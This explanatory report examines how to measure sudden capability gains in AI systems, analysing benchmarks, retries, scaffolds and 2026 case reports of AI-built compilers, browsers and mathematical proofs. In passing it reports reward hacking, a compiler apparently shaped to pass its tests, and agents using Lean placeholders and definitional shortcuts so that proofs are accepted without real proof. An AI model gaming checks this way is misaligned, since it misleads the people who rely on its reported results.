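# Measuring sudden capability gains in AI systems: case reports, benchmarks and expert evaluation

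## What is a sudden capability gain, and what evidence could show one?

An AI system's capability is what it can do when given a task, such as fixing a bug, proving a theorem or translating a program into another language. Researchers track capabilities by testing each new system and fitting a trend line to the results. A sudden capability gain is a rise clearly larger than the trend line predicts for the same period. Many recent claims of such gains rest on developers' accounts of single large projects, such as a C compiler that AI agents wrote from scratch. These accounts describe what a system achieved, but most cover only one system, and measuring a change requires comparing two.

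Decisions depend on the difference. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many frontier developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that capability measurements also inform funding and regulation, and that policymakers want warning of what agents may soon do at scale.

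### The quantity to be measured

Take a stated kind of task, say porting a mid-sized software library to another language so that all its tests pass. Let p_old be the share of attempts at such tasks that the older system completes, and p_new the share for the newer one. The change in capability is

Δ = p_new − p_old

provided that both systems had the same budget, the same surrounding software and the same human help. Without that proviso Δ is still a number, but part of it may be the effect of money or of a helpful engineer. For the gain to be sudden, Δ must also clearly exceed the change that earlier releases would have led an observer to expect over the same months.

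A model's score also depends on the software around it. A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a project, it needs a program, called a scaffold, that runs its commands, shows it the results, keeps its notes and calls it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness and defines an agent as a model plus its harness. The paper reports that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a provider's content filter had killed the coordinating agent, and the harness then put out a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who scored only the outcomes would have attributed those failures to the model. So when a new model arrives together with a new scaffold, Δ measures their combined effect, and separating the two effects requires extra runs of the old model in the new scaffold.

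Elicitation is the effort put into getting a system's best performance, through scaffold, prompts, budget and retries. It is rarely equal for the two systems being compared. A developer who spends weeks tuning prompts for the new model but reuses an old score for its predecessor inflates Δ, perhaps without noticing.

Retries deserve their own arithmetic. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

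pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system succeeds on 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A laboratory that moved from one attempt to twenty could therefore report a large improvement without changing the system. Typical performance would still be 5%, while the best case, with someone to pick out the good attempt, would be a finished project. Both are worth knowing, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that the best case is the better early warning, because what works today only under favourable conditions may soon work widely.

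The formula overstates the benefit of retries when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose System A has a 50% chance of solving any task on each try, while System B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Both average 50%, but with eight tries per task, System A solves 99.6% of the tasks at least once and System B still solves 50%. Real agents behave partly like System B. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, in repeated runs published by METR, the organisation behind the Kwa paper, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of agent-task pairs. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

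### Three kinds of evidence

A case report is a published account of one AI system attempting one large task, usually without a comparison run. It can show that at least one attempt, with a given amount of money and help, produced a given artefact. It provides one observation for estimating p_new and none for estimating p_old. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of only 5%, and the rate could be lower still if the writer leaves out the number of attempts. The older system may have failed at the task, or nobody may have tested it.

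Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this for the method they promote, the open-world evaluation, which is a deliberate test on one or a few long real-world tasks. Because such runs are few, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. But the method can cover tasks that are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times for an average, such as the C compiler, which cost about $20,000.

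A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run on many systems. It yields estimates of both p_old and p_new on the same tasks, which is why nearly every trend line in this field comes from benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks and computed its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one score per model from many benchmarks. Benchmarks always measure typical performance, on tasks that a program can grade and with a budget per task low enough to fund the whole test.

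In structured expert evaluation, specialists grade AI output using tasks and criteria chosen beforehand. They can judge whether work that passes its tests is any good, which an automatic score usually can't show. Kapoor and colleagues credit expert review with catching partial successes, brittle workarounds and reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. Expert review takes many hours of scarce specialists' time, which evaluators are often tempted to save. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert graders, but the commonly quoted scores come from a version graded by a language model.

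### Level, step and slope

People use "jump" for three different events. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and tests each on the same benchmark. The scores below are invented.

| | Release 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher level only | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| One-off step | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| Lasting change of slope | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 |

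In the top row, every release sets a record, but there is no sudden gain. A headline about a "best score ever" could describe any of the rows. In the middle row, release 4 scores four points above the old line, and progress then returns to four points per release, so the lead stays the same. In the bottom row, the rate of improvement doubles, so the distance from the old line grows with each release. The slope ratio, which is the rate of improvement after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, is 2.

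At release 4, the step and the change of slope both give a score of 36. However carefully that model is tested, only the scores from releases 5 and 6 can tell them apart. A lucky measurement would also look the same at release 4, but a second score of 36 at release 5 would reveal it. Even with later data, the choice of date can mislead. Starting the "after" period of the middle row at release 3 gives (44 − 28)/3, or 5.3 points per release, and a slope ratio of 1.33, although the slope never changed.

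In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's model o3 lay above their long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They wrote only that the trend in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster, which was about as much as one data point could support.

### Why smooth progress can look sudden

All of this assumes a scale on which the earlier trend is smooth, but the choice of scale can itself create a jump. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the project succeeds with probability s^100.

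| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | about 0 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

On a test of single steps, moving from 0.95 to 0.99 is a four-point gain near the top of the scale, the sort of result people read as a plateau. On the 100-step project, the same move raises the success rate from almost zero to more than a third. The last column gives H, the number of steps at which success falls to one half, using the formula H = ln(0.5)/ln(s) from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025).

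If the error per step halves with every release, from 8% to 4%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, success on the 100-step project rises from 0.02% to 1.7%, 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. An observer who fitted a straight line to the first three success rates would report a sudden gain at the fourth release, even though the error per step was exactly on trend.

Real agents can do much worse over many steps than this model predicts from their accuracy on one. Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, told it which words to look up, and had it keep a running sum. Most models were near-perfect on the first step, but the best model in that comparison, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the record already contained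 many, though this did not happen with models that reason at length before answering. *h1* (2025) reports a wider gap for a model trained only on single school-maths problems. The model solved 86.8% of single problems but only 6.7% of problems that chained four together. It would have solved 57% of the chained problems if its errors were independent.

Recovery has the opposite effect, since an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish despite many bad steps. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that an early GPT-4 model had kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with only 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the log had contradicted the mistake while the run was still going, and in 88% of those cases the agents did nothing about it. A language model did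 the annotation, and a sample of failures can't show how often agents recover. Still, there is room for improvement, and a new system could become much better at long projects through better recovery alone, with no change in s.

The model is also hard to check from ordinary test results. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed a continuous version, with a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and an average over many constant failure rates looks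 the same as a declining rate. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao's reanalysis of such runs gave some support to failure rates that rise within a task for five frontier models in METR's older data, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human times.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

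Researchers had already debated much of this question for gains that appear as models get larger, rather than over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition became a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

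In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps came from the scoring rule. A model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a digit. If all L tokens must be right, accuracy is roughly the per-token success rate to the power L, as in the 100-step project. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of tokens that would need editing, the curve became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

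Some researchers replied by criticizing the smooth metrics. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is off by one token but wrong by 7,000, so edit distance may reward an answer more for looking right than for correct arithmetic. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models of three sizes on multiple-choice exams using two continuous metrics and still found the jumps.

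*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) takes a different line.

Berti and colleagues describe the experiment, which used 200 to 250 small networks at each size, identical except for the random seed that starts their training. Near the critical size, the results fell into two clusters, networks that had learned the task and networks that had not, and the clusters remained visible under continuous metrics. The share of successful networks rose smoothly with size. A curve with one network per size can therefore jump or rise smoothly depending on the seeds, which is a problem for anyone comparing one flagship model with its single predecessor.

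Evidence from larger groups of models suggests that capabilities change gradually. Sun and Wang analysed results for thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases of sudden gains, because abrupt changes also appear in continuous measures during single training runs.

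For someone who wants a finished project, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short period of training. Reasoning tasks often consist of many such hurdles in a row. A developer who knew the steps of a project and the success rate on each could predict the sharp rise. But for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into steps until someone has solved it, so even an exact forecast of a model's average error may not be enough to predict which projects it will be the first to finish.

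## What do published reports of large AI-built projects claim, and what did checking find?

During 2026, developers published reports of AI systems finishing projects that would take people months. The best-known reports cover a C compiler, a web browser, rewrites of two popular JavaScript tools, two results on famous mathematical problems, and research papers that agents wrote faster than anyone could read them. The strength of each report as evidence depends on details that headlines leave out, such as how much people helped, how many attempts came before, and what outsiders found when they examined the result.

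Kapoor and colleagues surveyed large AI-built projects and found that the write-ups often come only from the experimenters, with little independent verification. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relation to task difficulty.

### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

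The scaffold was a simple loop that restarted each agent as soon as it finished a task. Agents claimed tasks by writing a small file into a shared folder. Carlini says that most of his effort went into the environment around the agents. He searched for good test suites, wrote checking scripts, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built automatic checks to prevent this. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an early outside test, understates the human contribution by describing it as writing test cases.

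The project then stalled on the Linux kernel because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by writing a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the remainder, and if it failed, the program could narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. So a person supplied the idea that got the project past its hardest obstacle, and Carlini doesn't say how many hours he spent on such work.

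Unlike most case reports, Carlini's covers older models. He had given the same project to the whole Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This is good evidence of a gain between releases, but the size of the gain is hard to judge because Carlini gives no scores or budgets for the older models and no count of abandoned runs. He also doesn't say whether the older models had 16 parallel agents and the GCC comparison. Compiling Linux is also an all-or-nothing criterion, so a steady fall in errors can appear as a sudden success.

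The 99% pass rate came from tests that had guided the agents' work. John Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for finding compiler bugs, examined how the compiler handled other programs. Two of the group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate random C programs. YARPGen predicts what each program should print, but Csmith can't, so testers compile its programs with two compilers and compare the output. According to results on the project's issue tracker, the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

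Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, used a tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines, and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler ran overnight on about 200,000 random programs from each generator and mistranslated none of them. If the tests were independent, the failure rate on such programs is below about 0.0015%, with 95% confidence.

That result bears on a prediction by Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compared the design to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and found nothing novel in it. Several choices looked to him like attempts to pass tests, and he concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite. The failure rates on the issue tracker support his prediction, though the short list of repairs is evidence against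 it. Regehr says the compiler could easily have been too specialised for its tests to be helped by a modest set of fixes, but it wasn't. However, his tools cover only part of C, and he expects more bugs outside that part. The 11 he found were elementary, the kind a programmer makes without reading the language standard closely. He doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner replies that the code of GCC and LLVM, the project Clang belongs to, was clearly in the model's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of it into the language Rust. Lattner doesn't hold this against the compiler, since he learned from GCC himself when building Clang. But it means the project tested Claude's ability to reproduce a well-documented kind of program.

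Carlini also lists the compiler's faults. It relies on GCC to compile one piece of the Linux start-up code, because its own output exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

Since then, people have mostly studied the compiler rather than used it. Regehr published his repaired copy but wrote that, to people who work on production compilers, the original "isn't even a useful prototype". A volunteer packaged it for the Arch Linux operating system in late March, and the package page, AUR's *claudes-c-compiler* (2026), shows one vote. The code also changed after the report came out, so outside testers have to record which version they tested. For his demonstration video, Carlini had used GCC's assembler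 and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own were still buggy. Within days, harshanu.space listed an assembler and a linker among the parts Claude had written from scratch.

### A browser with no version to build

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, published Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. It says that hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin, the engineer in charge, linked to the code and showed the browser on screen, but he gave no build instructions, test results or cost. The only usage figure he gave was a total of "trillions of tokens" for the company's experiments.

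Two days later, a developer using the pseudonym embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the developer also reported that none of the last 100 commits, or saved versions, compiled cleanly. The developer suspected that the browser had never compiled.

*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) gives Lin's side. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, tried the browser and then interviewed Lin, who showed it loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow. Lin explained that agents could commit code containing small errors, because requiring every version to compile would have held up the other agents. He described a stable rate of errors, with each one fixed a few commits later.

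The commit count helps to reconcile the two accounts. The project had nearly 30,000 commits. If they were spread evenly over one week, the last 100 would cover roughly half an hour of work, or less than two hours if they were spread over the three weeks that Lin gives for the whole research project. A search of so short a period can't show that the browser never compiled, but it does show that a reader who followed Cursor's link had no version known to work, which Lin could have prevented by naming one.

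It is also hard to tell from the original report how much people contributed. Lin told Willison that nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it. But he had been working on the browser since November, first with single agents and older models. He reports that several ways of organising the agents failed. In one, 20 agents waited on each other so much that they did the work of two or three. Getting the prompts right took extensive experimentation. Lin also used the browser to measure and improve the scaffold, so by the final week he had tuned the scaffold on the same task he used to demonstrate it.

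Lin's description of the browser as built "from scratch" also needs qualifying. The agents chose existing libraries for several jobs, including Taffy, which calculates page layouts. They switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because their own engine for it wasn't ready. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who says the agents' planning documents show them using the open-source browsers Servo and Chromium as guides.

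Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, scored the code at 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems it sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a good code base. The firm did not test how well the browser follows web standards, so its scores don't show how much of the browser works. Kapoor and colleagues later described the browser as able to render simple websites but far from production-ready. Lin never meant anyone to use it, and by late January he was running a new experiment that removed Taffy.

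### Rewrites of existing tools

When agents rewrite an existing program, testers can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the output, much as Carlini did with GCC. Kapoor and colleagues include a rewrite of Next.js, a framework for building websites, in their survey. A larger example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that it had moved from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner's figures are 535,496 lines, 11 days and one supervising engineer.

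That comes to about 48,700 lines a day. To read them all in an eight-hour day, an engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute, so engineers must rely mostly on tests and comparison with the old version to check the code. These checks can be very good, since a mature program usually has many tests, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The C compiler passed 99% of its test suites but mistranslated one in seven random programs generated by Csmith.

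A successful port is also weaker evidence of design ability than a new program would be, because the original developers had already decided how the parts should fit together and how to handle awkward cases. Porting is still valuable work, and it used to be expensive. But a comparison of Sumner's 11 days with the time it took to create Bun would have to subtract the time spent on those earlier decisions, and nobody knows how long they took.

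### Two results in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is the conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians have not proved it, but they have proved that at least some share of those zeros do, and the best proven minimum, from 2020, was about 42%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had raised it to more than 66%.

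According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical decision to it. The model generated over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers examined particular gaps, and the program Lean checked a version of the proof step by step. An independent proof by a different method has since reached the same bounds.

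That second proof has stronger support than any of the software projects. But the 600 ideas all come from a single successful run, and a reader would also want to know how many other famous problems people at the company had given the model.

The second result is larger and less settled. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, solutions can break down in finite time, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents running an internal model worked for 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

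OpenAI did not say what the project cost. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate of several million to about ten million dollars at customer rates, and a guess of around one million for OpenAI's own computing costs. The elapsed time is also misleading, because if all the agents ran throughout, 88 hours amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

Mathematicians had not finished checking the 166-page report by late September. The first two papers on it accept the construction as stated and study what it depends on, so they neither confirm nor refute it. The Clay Institute said the problem "has apparently been settled", but described its own evaluation as deliberately unhurried. The proof covers versions of the problem with an outside force, but most people mean the version without one. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

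### What a proof in Lean leaves open

In Lean, a person or a model writes a proof as computer code, and a small program that many people have examined checks whether each step follows by the rules of logic. If the program accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the formal statement being proved is true unless the program itself is faulty. Readers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, which removes most of the ordinary reasons to doubt a proof produced by thousands of agents in an unsupervised run.

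The guarantee applies only to the formal statement. For example, Lean would accept a correct proof that every even prime number above 2 is divisible by 7, which is true because there are no such numbers. A long technical statement can be empty in the same way without looking absurd. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case from the theory of gases in which a statement referred to a class of functions that contained only the zero function. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the problem.

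Models also take shortcuts. An audit of 44 model-written proofs that Lean had compiled rejected 19 because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. The placeholder is easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. A shortcut inside a definition is harder to find because it changes the meaning of the statement without adding to that list. In 2026, one group of agents used this kind of shortcut to pass 34 of 71 tasks.

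Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in words. For the Navier–Stokes proof, that means checking that "smooth", "force" and "solution" mean the same in the code as in the Clay Institute's problem. This check is part of the review still under way. It is much less work than checking 166 pages of argument, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

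Lean cannot check whether someone has already proved a result. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that a mostly automatic system went through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Experts graded 200 of them and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful, most of them rediscoveries.

A proof checker also cannot settle the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for about a year with Claude and Codex on closely related equations, building on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They posted their own Lean-checked proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to Codex. Anyone using the run to measure capability would have to state whether the model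 had a hint, because a proof is easier to find after learning that a particular approach is close to working.

### Papers faster than anyone can review them

Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, also ran their own experiment. They gave groups of agents a field or topic, a collection of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. In a few weeks the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, none of which anyone has run. The drafts total 1,699 pages, excluding the agents' research notes.

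The pair paid $800 a month for subscriptions. They estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered prices, nearly 19 times as much. Carlini's $20,000 for the compiler is a metered price, so much of the 25-fold difference between it and the $800 comes from how the companies charge.

Unlike most case reports, this one comes with everything the agents wrote, including notes that never became papers. The prompts are also public. How much of the work is correct remains unknown. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they expect a full review to take months. They had not yet compared the Lean statements with the claims in the drafts.

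Finding no errors is limited evidence that a paper is correct, because reviewers miss many errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript. If three papers each contained one serious error, and a reviewer had a one-in-three chance of noticing each, all three would pass with probability (2/3)^3, or about 30%. The agents' own reviews add some protection, and the pair had models from one company check work produced with the other's. But models tend to make the same mistakes, and in one study a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

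The experiment also suggests that sudden gains can come from changes in how people use models. Earlier in 2026, the two researchers had built several generations of tools to direct agents step by step, and none produced a body of useful results. When they dropped the tools and told agents to proceed without them, results arrived within a day. They used the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for most of the work, but some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that their own tools had been limiting the models. If they're right, at least part of the jump came from a change in elicitation. They can't say how large a part, since they used the older model mainly on their narrowest topic and didn't systematically track which model produced which result.

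In September, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had resolved more than 100 further open problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts from that model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Outside review has hardly begun, so the number of new and correct theorems is unknown. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need nearly 14 years to review them all, though those with Lean proofs should be quicker to check.

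### How people arrive at "months of human work"

Reports of this kind usually include a figure for how long the project would have taken people. Researchers can hire people and time them on short benchmark tasks, but nobody hires a second team to build a whole project, such as a browser, for comparison. The figure is therefore always an estimate, and writers arrive at it in quite different ways.

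Reports often simply assert how long the work would take a human team. Lin wrote that Cursor was exploring projects that typically take human teams months. Fortune (2026) repeated that the browser could take a human team months, and Software Improvement Group wrote that it would usually take months. Neither of the later reports gives a separate calculation. All three claims may come from one sentence in Cursor's report, which doesn't state the size of the team or how finished the browser would be.

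Another approach is to compare the project with an older one. R&D World compares the browser's six days with about six months for Netscape in the 1990s and 29 months for the first version of Chrome. But those teams shipped products to the public. A fair comparison would measure how long Chrome took to reach the same stage as the AI-built browser, when it could load a few pages slowly with JavaScript turned off, but such dates are rarely recorded.

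Software Improvement Group divided the size of the browser's code by the average output of Rust developers and arrived at 110 person-years of work. If the firm used the 3 million lines it quotes, the implied rate is about 27,000 lines per developer per year. R&D World puts the browser at 1.3 million lines, which would be 48 person-years at the same rate. Even the lower number is far more than most people would understand by "months", since a team of ten working for six months puts in five person-years.

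The method also counts every line as work that a person would have done, so unnecessary code inflates the estimate of human time saved. AI agents write much code that people would leave out. Carlini noticed that models often rewrite functions that already exist, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler works out floating-point calculations in advance, which programs rarely need and which adds code that can go wrong.

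Experts can also estimate the effort from experience. Regehr thinks that many programmers couldn't write a compiler as capable as Claude's in six months. At the rate implied for the browser, the compiler's 100,000 lines would take one developer nearly four years. The two figures are compatible, since Regehr says only that six months would be too short for many people, but they leave a wide range of possible estimates. Experts can also be badly wrong. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to write a tool for analysing C programs in two weeks and was still fixing bugs a year later.

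The usual measures of research output are even less precise. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that if most of their 45 papers survive review, the agents will have done more in a few weeks than a typical researcher publishes in years. This comparison treats all papers as equal and depends on a review that hasn't happened. The age of a problem is no better as a measure. The Riemann hypothesis has been open since 1859, but nobody knows how many hours mathematicians have spent trying to raise the percentage that Claude improved.

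All of these estimates also leave out the human work that went into the AI project itself. The labour saved by the compiler is the time a human team would have needed, minus both the weeks or days Carlini spent on tests and scaffolding and the work still needed to bring the code up to the standard that team would have reached. Regehr's 11 fixes suggest that some of this remaining work may take little effort, though the browser's maintainability score suggests that it may sometimes take more work than starting again.

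### What each report leaves out

The table covers the five reports with the fullest public record. For the two mathematical results, it follows Gusev and Bernal Neira's summary.

| Report | Cost | Human help | Attempts | Older models | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | About $20,000 | Described, hours missing | Count missing | Described, scores missing | Random tests and code reviews |
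| Browser | Missing | Partly described, hours missing | Failed designs described, count missing | Brief remarks only | Failed build, working demo, code analysis |
| Zeta zeros | Tokens only | Described, hours missing | Ideas within one run only | Missing | Second proof by another method |
| Navier–Stokes | Tokens only | Mostly missing, origin of ideas in dispute | Missing | Missing | Incomplete |
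| Agent-written papers | Fees and a rough metered estimate | Prompts published | All output published | Some results, no systematic record | Partial, by the experimenters |

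## How does the choice of which cases to publish distort the picture?

Most reports of large AI-built projects leave out the number of attempts. This matters because readers see only a fraction of what people attempt with AI systems. Someone has to choose a task, decide how many times to try it, keep one of the runs and write it up, and then other people have to pass the news on. Cases drop out at every step, and most of them are failures.

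An increase in published successes is a less reliable sign that systems have improved when people change how they filter cases or how often they try. More attempts produce more successes to report, even with the same systems. Epoch AI noted in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that attempts on one famous list of mathematical problems had grown dramatically by the end of 2025.

### From a task to a headline

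How people choose tasks is easiest to see in mathematics, because many of its open problems are on public lists. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", and described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

The best-known list is a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, 1,217 of them so far. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys AI claims about open problems, and 14 of its 50 selected cases are Erdős problems. It treats the cases as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, and warns against using them to count how many problems AI has solved.

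Researchers occasionally publish how they selected their cases. *OEIS Open* (2026) used the model Gemini to select 500 conjectures about number sequences from a pool of 2,649, with instructions to avoid trivial and famous problems and to choose "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". A success rate on those 500 therefore measures performance on problems chosen partly because they seemed suitable for a prover. Developers who choose a showcase project probably make a similar selection without recording it.

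Developers have a reason to publish their successes and leave out their failures, because successes attract customers and investors. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the industry's financial incentives reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give a small example. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This claim doesn't appear in the 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanied the release.

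Users have less at stake, but a person who spends an evening on an open problem and makes no progress has little to post. Sceptics have the opposite incentive, because an absurd mistake makes a better post than a correct answer to a routine question. They can also stop at the first failure, or test a cheap model with a small budget.

News of an AI result often spreads before anyone has checked it. In early 2026, social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving Erdős problem 333, which already had a published solution. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and how attention leads to more attempts. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed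 as open. Interest in the site rose sharply, and more AI results followed.

### More attempts or a better system?

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of completing a project on each attempt. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A developer can raise that chance by making more attempts or by building a better system.

| | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
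|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| Ten times the attempts | 2% | 100 | 87% | 2 |
| Ten times the success rate | 20% | 10 | 89% | 2 |

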